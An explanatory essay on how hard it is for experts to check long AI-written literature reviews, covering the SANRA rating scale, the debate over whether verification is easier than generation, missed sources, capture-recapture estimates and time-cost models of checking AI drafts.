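# Can experts judge long AI-generated work? The example of a literature review

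## What is being judged when someone judges a literature review?

A literature review is a text that finds, selects, summarises and weighs the published work on a question. Researchers write one before they start a project, students write one for a thesis, and journals publish long ones as articles. According to Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, a review gives its readers the background they need to understand a piece of research, and whoever reads the papers for it gains the knowledge of the field that good research depends on. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *LitReview Arena* that an influential review can also affect how researchers sort methods, which evidence they treat as settled and which gaps they think worth pursuing.

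AI systems now write literature reviews in minutes, and people's opinions of the results matter beyond the reader who asked for one. When developers evaluate how well a model does a task that has no answer key, they often have people rate its outputs. They can also use these ratings in training on human feedback, which adjusts a model to produce more of what human judges rate highly. Zhao and colleagues had both uses in mind. On their platform, 105 people who had written AI papers compared pairs of anonymous literature reviews, and the roughly 3,000 judgements help rank AI systems and could help train better ones. If readers miss a flaw, a researcher may rely on a bad text, developers may score the model too highly, and training on the ratings may make the model more likely to repeat the flaw.

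How someone judges a literature review depends partly on what kind it is. A systematic review gathers all the evidence that fits criteria set in advance, in order to answer one specific question. Cochrane, an international network founded in 1993, produces such reviews for health care and publishes a handbook on how to do them. Authors write their question, search methods and selection criteria into a protocol before they begin, because what they already know of the evidence could otherwise influence those choices (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024, *Starting a review*). At least two people then independently select the studies and extract the data. The work often takes more than two years after the protocol is published, according to the handbook's *Introduction* (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024).

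A narrative review needs no protocol and covers a subject more broadly than a systematic review. Its author interprets and criticises the sources. *SANRA* (Baethge, Goldbeck-Wood and Mertens, 2019) gives depression as an example. Whether to switch antidepressants when the first one fails is a question for a systematic review, while the general principles of diagnosing and treating depression suit a narrative one. Narrative reviews can still be careful, and some search systematically, as *Systematic vs. Narrative Reviews in Sport and Exercise Psychology* points out. But a judge can compare a review with its protocol only if it has one, and otherwise has to supply the standard.

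### Five things a judge may assess

In an invented case, a researcher asks an AI system for a narrative review of how night-shift work affects memory. The system returns 10,000 words with 120 cited works and 300 checkable claims, meaning statements that someone could compare with a source. A specialist would need 40 hours to review the same subject. This is a long output because it contains too many connected claims for a reader to check at a glance. It can go wrong in at least five ways. The studies in these examples are also invented.

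| What the judge assesses | The question | A failure in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Are the cited works real? | One of the 120 works is a trial with hospital nurses that nobody ever ran. |
| Claim support | Does the cited source say what the text says it does? | A sentence about memory rests on a study that measured only how alert the workers felt. |
| Coverage | How much of the relevant published work does the text include? | The largest long-term study of shift workers, which found no effect on memory, is missing. |
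| Synthesis | Do the sources add up to an account of what the field knows, disputes and lacks? | Studies that found harm stand next to studies that found none, with no mention that the two groups used different memory tests. |
| Usefulness | Would a researcher want to start from this text? | The last section recommends "more research with larger samples", which is no help in choosing the next experiment. |

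Whether the references exist is the most clear-cut of these, and early chatbots were notorious for inventing them. DeTemple, Störzer and colleagues (2026), in *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, gave ten AI writing tools and four surgeons in training the same request for a short literature review on liver surgery, with references from PubMed, an index of medical papers. The researchers found all of the surgeons' references in PubMed, but on average only 46% of the tools'. The tools were older than Google's Bard, which came out in 2023, so the figure is out of date. Lahlou and colleagues, who used newer models, regard invented content as mostly an early problem that developers are gradually fixing.

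Lahlou and colleagues found a subtler problem when they had Anthropic's model Claude write a literature review from 31 papers they had chosen on how food systems change. One passage correctly reported a Dutch study's finding that nature conservation brought in less than 10% of income for 81% of participating farms. Claude then used these figures to question whether market-based approaches to sustainability were financially viable. The original paper had used them to argue that subsidies had been essential. A judge who checked only the numbers would have missed this difference and accepted the passage. Lahlou and colleagues judged Claude's conclusion neither false nor true, which also describes much faulty claim support.

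The same text left out eleven of the 31 papers, an omission that doesn't make any sentence on the page wrong. The synthesis also failed, most visibly in another version, for which Claude had picked the papers itself. That version sorted the papers into categories that had no logical link to each other, and sometimes gave a paper's topic instead of its finding.

Usefulness is the overall verdict, and an expert can judge a draft more useful even if it is worse in one respect. In one comparison by Zhao and colleagues, of two drafts on how to measure the accuracy of medical image analysis, the expert thought one draft was better organised but preferred the other as a starting point, because it covered more and tied the choice of measure to clinical risks. Across the whole test, however, usefulness was closely related to organisation. When the researchers ranked nine AI systems and the human authors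 by each quality, the ranking by organisation correlated with the ranking by usefulness at 0.99 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.90 for coverage. They take this to mean that experts care more about a coherent account of the field than about the number of citations. That may well be right, but with only ten entrants, a few swapped places account for the difference between the two correlations.

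### SANRA, a scale for narrative reviews

Journal editors had to judge literature reviews long before AI wrote any. Between 2010 and 2017 three editors working at *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, the journal of the German Medical Association, developed the Scale for the Assessment of Narrative Review Articles, or SANRA. A rater gives 0, 1 or 2 points on each of six items, for a maximum of 12:

1. an explanation of why the article matters to its readers
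2. a statement of its aims
3. a description of the literature search
4. referencing
5. scientific reasoning, including how strong the evidence is
6. presentation of the relevant data

Scoring a manuscript takes about five minutes, according to a conference abstract by the same editors, *A Scale for the Assessment of Non-systematic Review Articles (SANRA)*.

To test the scale, Baethge and colleagues took 30 consecutive narrative reviews submitted to the journal in 2015. The three editors, each with at least ten years' experience, scored every manuscript without seeing one another's scores. The totals averaged 6.0 and ranged from 1 to 12. Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether the items vary together as they would if they all reflected one underlying quality, was 0.68, where 1 is the best possible value. The intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in scores comes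 from differences between manuscripts rather than disagreement between raters, was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.88).

The 0.77 applies to the average of three people's scores, but an editor or reader would more often use the scale alone. For a single rater, the published statistics imply a figure of 0.52. The manuscripts' scores varied 4.3 times as much as rater disagreement alone would produce, which gives 1 − 1/4.3 = 0.77 for the average of three raters and (4.3 − 1)/(4.3 + 2) = 0.52 for one. On individual items, all three editors gave the same mark in 31% of cases and were within one point of each other in another 57%. In the remaining 13%, one editor gave the lowest mark and another gave the highest.

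These raters had also designed the scale, and Baethge and colleagues warn that people less familiar with it may agree less. Other raters did agree closely in *Understanding Exercise-Induced Hypoalgesia*, which applied SANRA to 17 narrative reviews and reported a kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.845. But raters can agree on scores that are wrong. SANRA scores matched the journal editors' decisions only modestly, with accepted manuscripts averaging 6.6 points and rejected ones 5.1.

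Earlier versions had a seventh item, on how well written and accessible the manuscript was. The editors deleted it because their marks for it differed too much. This makes sense, since an item whose mark depends on who is marking adds mostly noise. Deleting it may even help when the text is AI-written, because Lahlou and colleagues found that such text always looks well written at first glance, so its marks for style would probably be too high. But the deletion also shows that the makers of a scale like this keep the qualities raters can agree on in a few minutes, which can leave out important ones.

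Imagine that the night-shift review scores 12 out of 12. It explains why shift work matters, states its question, describes a search, cites a reference for every key statement, separates trials from surveys and gives the numbers. A model can do all of this on request. Human authors already consult the list as they write. *Pregnancy-Recognized Obstructive Sleep Apnea and Maternal–Fetal Outcomes* has an appendix that matches its passages to the six items and notes that this is not an independent rating. High scores are not rare, at least among published articles. *Insights into Metabolically Healthy Obesity* scored 14 narrative reviews, and all of them got between 10 and 12 points.

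A text can score 12 and still have much wrong with it. *Omics Science and Social Aspects in Detecting Biomarkers for Diagnosis, Risk Prediction* reproduces the wording of the search item, under which a text earns full marks for describing its search in detail, whether or not the search found the right works. Full marks for referencing are supposed to mean that the references support the key statements, but a rater can't open 120 works in five minutes. In that time, a rater can see only that a reference is there and that its title sounds right.

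Baethge and Jergas later measured how often that impression is wrong. Their *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025) pooled 46 studies that had compared some 32,000 references and quotations in the medical literature with their sources. A quotation here is any statement credited to a source, even if it is paraphrased. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way and 8.0% are seriously wrong, usually because the source does not support the claim at all. At those rates, the night-shift review's 300 claims would include about 51 errors, 24 of them serious. The studies varied widely and mostly covered research articles by human authors, so these figures give a sense of scale but don't predict the error rate for AI.

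The missing long-term study is harder to catch than any of these errors. SANRA has no item for coverage. A rater can take off a point under scientific reasoning when the evidence looks selective, but only a rater who knows this study exists can do so for its omission. The error counts don't include such omissions either, because none of the 46 studies checked for references that should have been included but weren't.

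## Why does checking a literature review take the knowledge needed to write it?

People commonly believe that checking work is easier than doing it. This belief fits a missing study poorly, because only an informed judge can notice the gap, but it holds for some other kinds of work. A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid by reading along its rows, columns and boxes. Jason Wei gives another example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), which is programs that come with a test suite, a set of inputs with known correct results. Reading someone else's code is tedious, but running the tests is quick. Some mathematical proofs are also written so that a computer can check every step.

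Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that judging is easier than doing for many kinds of work. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build, and employers judge their staff in a fraction of the time the work takes. Leike's example closest to a literature review is peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Leike estimates that a NeurIPS paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviewers spend about 12 hours in total assessing it. Even so, separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

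Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since most submissions are rejected and even two committees deciding at random would often reject the same paper. More importantly, the 12 hours don't include the years the reviewers spent learning the subject, and the conference draws its reviewers largely from people who write such papers. The example is good evidence that checking takes less time than writing, but not that it takes less knowledge.

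Leike and Wei both allow for exceptions. Leike mentions nutritional supplements, which are often poor because buyers would need a laboratory to test them, and wonders how much easier checking is without feedback from the world. If a programmer suspects a hidden flaw in some code but may not run it, rewriting the code could be easier than finding the flaw. Nobody can run a literature review, so anyone checking one is always in that programmer's position. Wei notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay might take longer than writing the essay.

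John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in the LessWrong post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that people who believe checking is easier than solving tend to think of problems like sudoku. Computer scientists group these problems together because their solutions are easy to check, so using them to support the belief is circular. As a counterexample, Wentworth offered computer programs that eventually stop. Anyone can write one in a line, but no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

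Paul Christiano, who had earlier worked on training from human feedback at OpenAI, replied in the comments that a customer doesn't have to accept incomprehensible work. Someone who asks for a program that stops, and gets one too convoluted to judge, can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. He conceded that a dishonest author can hide a flaw in one place while the checker has to look everywhere, but said that AI could help with the search and that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. He had looked at results from a contest for programs that secretly misbehave, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone showed them where to look.

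Wentworth answered that reviewing papers looks easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. He added that the lack of any example of a flaw too hard to confirm didn't prove much, since people would mostly fail to notice such flaws. Christiano replied that difficulty comes in degrees, so one can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to notice. This seems right. For example, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the mistake.

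The thread's most useful remark for literature reviews came from another commenter, who agreed that a specific problem is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, but added that it is much harder to confirm that there are no problems. Recent work supports the part about specific problems. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) introduces a system that separates proposing an error in a solution from validating it. On competition- and research-level problems, the system reduced the number of invalid solutions that people had to review by an average of 46% compared with voting-based methods, while wrongly rejecting valid solutions at the same low rate.

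Wentworth returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), arguing that deep research into a keyboard or a refrigerator will usually show that it is worse than it needed to be, in ways the buyer missed because they didn't know what to pay attention to. One commenter objected that Christiano's side needs only the weaker claim that judging a thing takes less work than making one as good. Both can be true of a literature review, since checking one may well take fewer hours than writing it and still require a judge who knows what to pay attention to.

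### What a judge needs to know for each check

A judge needs no knowledge of the subject to find out whether the 120 works cited in the night-shift review exist. Anyone can type the titles into an index, and a program can do it faster.

To check whether a source supports a claim, a checker needs the source and the ability to understand it. *Verified, not generated* (2026), on AI-written study materials for a university course, points out that a checker with a fixed set of documents only has to compare the text with them, rather than assess an open-ended range of claims. The comparison still takes subject expertise. In the night-shift review, one sentence about memory cites a study of alertness, and a checker who opens the study has to recognise that a reaction-time test doesn't measure memory. A psychology graduate who has never read about shift work could do this. Christiano's advice to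 send work back also helps, because a checker can ask for the supporting passage and page number with every claim.

A text can report a source faithfully and still mislead if the source is wrong. In the comments on the 2024 post, Wentworth imagines reading a paper on how a certain protein affects inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for signs of sloppy statistics or invented data, but can't tell from the paper alone whether its result is basically correct. The reader also needs to know what other studies found, which a literature review is supposed to provide.

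Synthesis therefore takes knowledge of the field. The night-shift review places studies that found harm next to studies that found none, so a judge can see the contradiction. But the judge has to know the studies to see that the two groups used different memory tests, and has to know how results on those tests usually differ to decide whether the tests explain the contradiction. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for work that lacks clear criteria and that people judge with systematic errors. They are writing about AI safety research, but the description also fits weighing sources. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He expects more trouble with conceptual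 research, where the main way to check an idea is to think about it. A literature review contains both kinds of work, and synthesis is mostly conceptual.

Researchers know best what they want from a literature review, so they can judge part of its usefulness without help. But a researcher who picks the next experiment from the review's list of open questions relies on those questions still being open. If somebody has already answered one of them in a paper that the review leaves out, the list is misleading but looks just as useful.

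Coverage demands the most knowledge, for reasons that one can set out in steps:

1. A wrong claim is on the page, usually with a reference that tells the judge where to look. A missing work leaves nothing on the page to look up.
2. The judge therefore has to learn about the work from somewhere else, which means from memory, from another person or text, or from a new search.
3. A judge who remembers the work has already done some of the reading that writing the review requires.
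4. A judge who searches for it repeats part of the writer's job, and has to read enough of each result to tell whether it belongs.
5. One important omission is enough to show that coverage is poor. To be sure that nothing important is missing, the judge has to know or search the whole field.

Checking the review takes the knowledge needed to write it, but it should still take less than the specialist's 40 hours, because a judge who repeats the search doesn't have to draft 10,000 words afterwards. The judge can also use shortcuts. If many of the 120 cited works cite a study that the night-shift review never mentions, the judge can notice this from their reference lists. If the review states that nobody has followed shift workers for more than a year, a sceptical reader can search for a longer study. These shortcuts should catch a famous study more often than an obscure one, and someone still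 has to decide whether the studies they find matter. An AI model that judges only the text of the review has the same difficulty.

### One collection of papers, six literature reviews

Lahlou and colleagues, who caught Claude misusing the figures on Dutch farms, ran into omissions throughout their experiment. Their team of four spent six months on it and knew the practical side of the subject well from collecting 600 case studies of sustainable food projects in 35 countries. They gathered about 180 papers, starting with a search by hand, then asked ChatGPT for more and eventually had 280. Two of them, Annabelle Gouttebroze and Julian Madera, separately gave every paper one to three stars for relevance and quality. Their ratings had a kappa, a measure of agreement, of 0.31, where chance would give 0.

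After discussing their differences, the two settled on the 31 papers they considered most relevant. Claude also rated the papers, and its top 31 included only six of theirs, about 20%. That is close to what chance would produce. Two random selections of 31 papers from the 280 would share 3.4 on average, and would share six or more about one time in nine.

Lahlou and colleagues attribute the small overlap to the model's preference for mainstream work. They may be right, but they had no second human list for comparison. Even Gouttebroze and Madera agreed only modestly before their discussion, so another pair of researchers might also have chosen a rather different 31. People and models agreed even less, with a kappa of 0.17 for Madera and Claude and −0.01 for Gouttebroze and ChatGPT. Each figure comes from one person and one model, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement is due to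 the model and how much to the person.

The team then had Claude write a 1,500-word literature review from each list, using the same prompt. Review A, from Claude's own selection, was politically neutral and built its account around the Multi-Level Perspective, a standard theory in which innovations grow in protected niches and then change the wider system. Review B, from the researchers' selection, described food systems as partly a product of colonisation and economic domination, and it listed criticisms of the Multi-Level Perspective without explaining the theory. The researchers hadn't asked for either slant. Lahlou and colleagues think Review B was more critical because the human list contained more work from outside the Western mainstream. Some of the difference could also be luck, since they compared only one text per list and, as they say, the same prompt gives different results on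 different occasions.

Review A ended by calling for research on power and on the experience of the Global South. Review B showed that much of this research already existed. A judge who had only Review A would probably have thought the recommendation sensible, because nothing in the text contradicts it. Leaving out papers can make a review's claims about the field false, and a judge needs the missing papers to notice.

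Review B also had gaps, because Claude had left out eleven papers. Gouttebroze spent eight hours working out what was missing and putting it back, which Lahlou and colleagues say is longer than it would normally take to draft a literature review from existing notes. This omission was easy to find because the team had a list of what should have been there, but the researcher who ordered the night-shift review has no such list.

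Saadi Lahlou also tested the search. He knew of a theory called "arenas of development", which treats change as the result of conflict and negotiation, and he thought it fitted their data well. He didn't mention it to the others, to see whether the search would find it, and it didn't. This was in effect a planted-error test with only one omission, so it can't provide a rate. But if Lahlou hadn't already known the theory, the four researchers and several AI tools would have left it out.

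The researchers edited Review B into Review C, restoring the theory and the eleven papers and expanding the text to about 3,300 words. The last three versions, D to F, came from further exchanges with Claude. When asked to improve the earlier texts, Claude became steadily more radical, at one point suggesting that real change might require land occupations and food riots. Lahlou had Claude tone the text down because it went beyond what he believed, but a newcomer to the field might have taken it for the state of the art.

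Lahlou and colleagues call the general problem a "catch 22" because readers must already know the field to evaluate a literature review well, but they read literature reviews to get to know the field. They use the term "bias of ignorance" for what happens when a reader never comes across a paper, and so doesn't judge it at all and has no way of noticing this. They distinguish this bias from misjudging a paper's relevance.

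The experiment is small, and the team was judging reviews of its own field. They knew which version was which, and one of the six was their own edit, which included a theory Lahlou favoured and a concept he had invented. A supporter of the Multi-Level Perspective might have ranked the versions differently. The team admits that the 1,500-word limit probably made the drafts vaguer, and they expected their models to be obsolete within months. Their verdict that Review A was bland and mainstream is therefore mostly an opinion. Their findings about omissions are more reliable, because anyone can confirm that eleven papers were missing, that the search missed a known theory and that Review A presented well-studied questions as open.

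### Ways around the catch 22

One option is to use a judge who has already done the reading. A specialist on sleep and memory has spent years acquiring the knowledge that the check requires, and can reuse it for each new literature review. Wei describes this as front-loading, since each further check is quick once the judge has an answer key. The specialist could list the 30 works that any account of night-shift work and memory has to include, then compare each new draft with the list in minutes. This would save a lot of time for a developer who wants to test many AI systems on the same question.

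Someone still has to pay the specialist, and the list helps with only part of the checking. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while everyone who checks it has to reconstruct it. Each new draft weighs the sources differently, so even a specialist who knows the works still has to follow the argument. The list also goes out of date as new studies appear, and it reflects one person's view of which works matter, something Gouttebroze and Madera often disagreed about. The people who most want an AI-written literature review are often those who don't know the field yet.

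They could ask for two reviews. A reader who compares Review A with Review B discovers that A's open questions have answers and that B never explains the main theory, without having known either fact beforehand. This applies Christiano's reply, because the reader can find a gap in one review by reading the other and then only has to confirm it. Deciding whether a work found in one review deserved a place in the other takes some reading, but much less than mastering the field.

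Comparing two searches can give an estimate of how many works both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If two thirds of the second catch are marked, the first catch probably contained about two thirds of all the fish. *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches* (Spoor, Airey and colleagues, 1996) applies the method to publications. Its formula is N = M × n / m, where N is the estimated total number of works, M and n are the numbers that the two searches found, and m is the number that both found.

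Suppose one search on night-shift work and memory finds 80 relevant works and another finds 60, with 40 works in both. The estimated total is 80 × 60 / 40 = 120. Together the searches found 80 + 60 − 40 = 100 different works, so about 20 are still missing. This estimate is rough, and Spoor and colleagues' version for small samples, with their formula for its uncertainty, gives a total between about 105 and 134, with 5 to 34 works missing.

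In their own test, Spoor and colleagues searched for randomised trials in the journal *Diabetic Medicine*, once through a database and once by going through the issues by hand. They estimated that there were 160 trials in total, 2 of which neither search had found (95% confidence interval 0 to 6). *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles* reports that a systematic review of 40 articles on measuring the quality of trauma care had probably missed 3 (0 to 6).

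The calculation assumes that finding a work in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. Suppose that, besides the estimated 120 works, there are 50 older book chapters on shift work that neither search can reach. The searches still find 80 and 60 works with 40 in common, so the formula still gives 120, which suggests that 20 works are missing when 70 are. With 500 unreachable chapters the formula would also give 120, because works that neither search can find don't affect any of the three counts. A milder shared bias, where both searches tend to find the same easy works, has a smaller effect: the overlap grows and the estimated total shrinks.

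Real searches have such biases. Ewald and colleagues (2022) examined 265 references that were in the databases but that searches had missed. Of these, 30% had no abstract, compared with 11% of the references the searches had found. The missed references were also older, with 28% published before 1991, compared with 17% of those found. Lahlou and colleagues say that AI-written reviews rely on papers available online and tend to leave out books, chapters and older work. Two AI systems with this bias would find many of the same papers, which would make their coverage look better than it is.

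The method can also err in the other direction, especially when applied to the reference lists of finished literature reviews. An author may find a work and decide not to cite it, and the formula counts that as a failure to find it. For the two lists of 31 papers with six in common, the formula gives 31 × 31 / 6, or about 160 "most relevant" papers out of 280, but that number mostly reflects a disagreement about what is relevant.

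Statisticians can allow for dependence between searches with more elaborate models, but then the estimate depends on which model they choose. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a comparison of two models on two medical systematic reviews. For one review, the models estimated 82 and 127 missing articles, and for the other, 140 and 188.

Even an accurate estimate gives only the number of missing works. The 20 that two searches missed might be minor papers that repeat known findings, or they might include the largest long-term study of shift workers. To find out, someone has to look where neither search did, and has to know the field well enough to guess where that is.

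## How does the cost of checking grow with length?

Even someone who knows enough to check the night-shift review needs time to do it. If it takes six minutes per claim to open the source, find the right passage and compare it with the sentence, checking all 300 claims takes 30 hours, three quarters of the time a specialist would need to write the review. The six minutes is an assumption, because nobody seems to have published a measured time per claim for literature reviews. The closest real case, an AI-assisted report on ocean currents, is consistent with anything from about two to twelve minutes.

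On this assumption, a text that is twice as long takes twice as long to check. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a text contains no errors falls exponentially with its length. A 1,000-word text with 30 claims has about a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of containing no errors. For the night-shift review, which has 300 claims, the chance is about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰).

Real errors are probably not independent, because a model that misreads a study may cite it several times. The night-shift review makes an average of 2.5 claims for each of its 120 sources. If the model had a 1% chance of misreading each source, and got all the claims from a misread source wrong but every other claim right, the review would have a 0.99¹²⁰ = 30% chance of containing no errors. The average number of wrong claims would still be three.

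A low error rate also makes the search tedious. When 1% of claims are wrong, a checker spends ten hours for every error found. In an article that the Kansas Press Association republished as *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, compares this kind of work with airport security, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones. She adds that writers usually know when they have finished, while checkers don't know whether any errors remain.

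### Checking a sample

A checker can save time by checking a random 30 of the 300 claims, which takes three hours. If 12 of the 300 are wrong, the chance that all 12 are among the 270 unchecked claims is 270/300 × 269/299 × ... × 259/289, or about 28%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 12, the checker needs a sample of about 65. A sample of 30 without errors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it would occur about 5% of the time even if 27 claims were wrong.

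Sampling takes hardly any longer for a long text if the checker wants to estimate the error rate, but much longer if they want to find a particular error. A sample of 30 claims gives almost as good an estimate for a book with 3,000 claims as for the night-shift review, just as a poll of a large country needs hardly more people than a poll of a small one. But suppose the review has one decisive error, such as a sentence that reports harm from a trial that found none. A sample of 30 claims has only a 10% chance of catching it. For a 90% chance, the checker has to read 270 claims, which takes 27 hours. In a text twice as long, it would take 54 hours.

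A specialist can do better than checking claims at random by starting with those that the conclusions rest on. This requires following the argument, and some faults show up only to a reader who does so. Suppose the review assumes early on that reaction-time tests measure memory, and 40 later claims rely on this. Each of the 40 may report its source correctly, so a checker who compares several of them with their sources would pass them all. Or suppose one sentence says that harm appears only after ten years of night work, and another, many pages later, attributes it to the stress of the first few months. Both match their sources, but they contradict each other. A random sample of 30 of the 300 claims would include both sentences only about 1% of the time (30/300 × 29/299).

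The 300 claims form 44,850 pairs, and a text twice as long has about four times as many. Most pairs are unrelated and don't need to be compared, but the time needed to check an argument can still grow faster than its length. Even the full 30-hour check of all 300 claims can't reveal the missing long-term study.

### When does delegating save time?

Suppose the specialist checks every AI draft, accepts a share q of them and writes the rest from scratch. If checking takes V hours and writing takes H, the average total is V + (1 − q)H. Without AI it is H, so delegating saves time only if V < qH. With H = 40 and an assumed q of 0.6, checking must take less than 24 hours.

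| Approach | Checking | Redoing or repairing, on average | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist writes the review | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| AI draft, all 300 claims checked, rejected drafts rewritten | 30 | 16 | 46 |
| AI draft, all 300 claims checked, rejected drafts repaired in 10 hours | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| AI draft, 30 claims checked, rejected drafts rewritten | 3 | 16 | 19 |

The full check takes more time than it saves if the specialist throws rejected drafts away, but it saves time overall if the specialist can repair each one in ten hours. Ten hours may be optimistic for a 10,000-word text, since Gouttebroze needed eight hours to repair the omissions in a 1,500-word draft.

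Checking a sample looks best in the table because the table counts only time, and the specialist saves most of it by leaving 270 claims unread. A lenient check also tends to accept more drafts, which raises q and makes delegating look even better. The calculation therefore needs to include missed errors. Let m be the chance that an accepted draft contains a serious error that the specialist's own review would have avoided, and L the hours lost later to such an error. The condition becomes V < q(H − mL).

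With the three-hour sample, delegating therefore saves time only if mL is less than 35 hours. If the researcher uses the review to plan a 500-hour experiment that somebody has already done, delegating stops saving time once m exceeds 7%. If the review is background for a talk and an error wastes at most 20 hours, delegating with the sample saves time even when every accepted draft contains an error. So how much checking makes sense depends at least as much on how the reader will use the text as on its length.

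### Formal models from 2026

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a similar trade-off into a general model. A worker who delegates spends effort on checking and on redoing whatever the check catches, and bears a loss when an error gets through. They assume that each additional bit of checking catches fewer errors and takes more effort than the last. Under these assumptions, workers should switch abruptly between doing the task, delegating with a check and delegating without one. The rule V < qH also produces an abrupt switch. The specialist should delegate every review if checking takes 23 hours and none if it takes 25.

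Their main result is that an employer can get worse work than before AI, even when nobody is mistaken about their own interests. Checking takes the worker's time, but a missed error may mostly hurt the employer, so a worker who acts sensibly from their own point of view may check too little.

Huang and Vishnoi's team fitted their model to data from one clinician in a dataset of chest X-ray diagnoses. Working alone, the clinician was right about all 14 possible findings in 17 of 38 cases, and the AI was in 14 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician was right about all of them in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The team infers that the clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors. That estimate rests on the single case separating the clinician with AI help from the AI alone, and the team presents the exercise as an illustration of how to fit the model rather than a test of it. The model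 doesn't include the length of the work.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as a number of decisions, E, and assumes that a person has to inspect at least a fixed fraction of the output. Checking time therefore grows at least in proportion to E. The time spent giving instructions, correcting errors and splitting up the task also grows in proportion to E. In this model, a better AI reduces the human hours per decision, but a task with twice as many decisions still takes twice the hours.

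Liang acknowledges that most of this follows directly from the assumptions. In the simulations, human effort grows almost exactly in proportion to task size, but this is nearly inevitable because the average effort per decision is fixed. Liang also lists what would break the pattern: automatic tests or proofs, a high-level decision that settles many smaller ones, or an AI that learns during the task. A literature review involves some of these high-level decisions. For example, a specialist who decides which memory tests to trust settles dozens of claims at once.

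Even when checking grows in proportion to length, the amount needed can vary greatly with the reliability of each step. Liang calculates how often a person has to intervene to keep the chance of an error-free stretch of work above a chosen level. For a level of 80%, the formula gives an interval of 22 steps if each step is 99% reliable and 223 steps if each is 99.9% reliable. The night-shift review would need about 14 such checks in the first case and one or two in the second. Doubling the length of the review would double both numbers, but the difference between them would matter much more to the specialist.

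*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) presents a model in which costs grow more than proportionally with the number of discoveries, though it does not measure length in words. An AI system generates candidate discoveries, a verifier accepts some of them, and developers retrain the system on what it accepted. Suppose the verifier accepts every good candidate and 1% of bad ones. A batch with 100 new discoveries and 900 bad candidates yields 100 discoveries and 9 errors. Once the easy discoveries have run out and a batch contains only 5 new ones, the same verifier accepts more errors than discoveries.

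Avestimehr and colleagues also assume that the remaining discoveries become rarer, so that the number of candidates needed to find D of them is proportional to D^α, where α is greater than 1. If α were 1.5, ten times as many discoveries would take about 32 times as many candidates. If a person had to check each candidate, the amount of checking would grow just as fast. These are mathematical results, and whether they describe real research depends on whether discoveries become rarer in this way.

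Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that a research community can keep its literature reliable only while the time to check one text, multiplied by the number of texts, does not exceed the time its members together have for checking. The effort of writing used to keep the number of texts down. Ma notes that in October 2025 the preprint server arXiv began accepting computer science surveys only if they had passed peer review, because AI had made surveys so easy to write.

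Ma suggests that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a map of its claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions. To take invented figures, if a blueprint for the night-shift review took ten hours to make and saved each reader five, it would save time overall from the third reader on. Ma has built a prototype, but how much time a blueprint saves in practice is an open question.

### Measured times

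The report on ocean currents comes from *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026). Over five weeks in late 2025, 13 climate scientists used Google's model Gemini to write about the stability of the Atlantic currents that carry heat around the ocean. Gemini drafted the text, and the scientists corrected and extended it through 104 versions. The resulting report had about 8,000 words and drew on 79 papers. The software logged 46 hours and 33 minutes of work, including 7 hours and 28 minutes that four of the scientists spent going through the full report.

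If the report has as many claims per page as the night-shift review, it contains about 240 claims. On that estimate, the final pass took two minutes per claim and the whole project took twelve. A full check would probably take more than two minutes per claim, because the scientists already knew the text by the final pass. It would take less than twelve, because the project total includes writing, and by the team's count 58% of the final sentences had no counterpart in Gemini's draft. The participants guessed that such a report would normally take 100 to 200 hours. The study had no comparison group, the participants also co-wrote the paper, and the log could have missed work they did outside the software.

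More data is available on software. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. METR's staff examined 15 of Claude's submissions by hand and found none good enough to adopt as it stood. They estimated that fixing one would take 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes for the four that passed the original programmer's tests. People had needed 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks themselves.

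These numbers suggest that delegating would have saved time if checking a submission took less than 36 minutes (78 − 42). But the repair times are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original code, and METR gave no figure for checking. The model is also long out of date.

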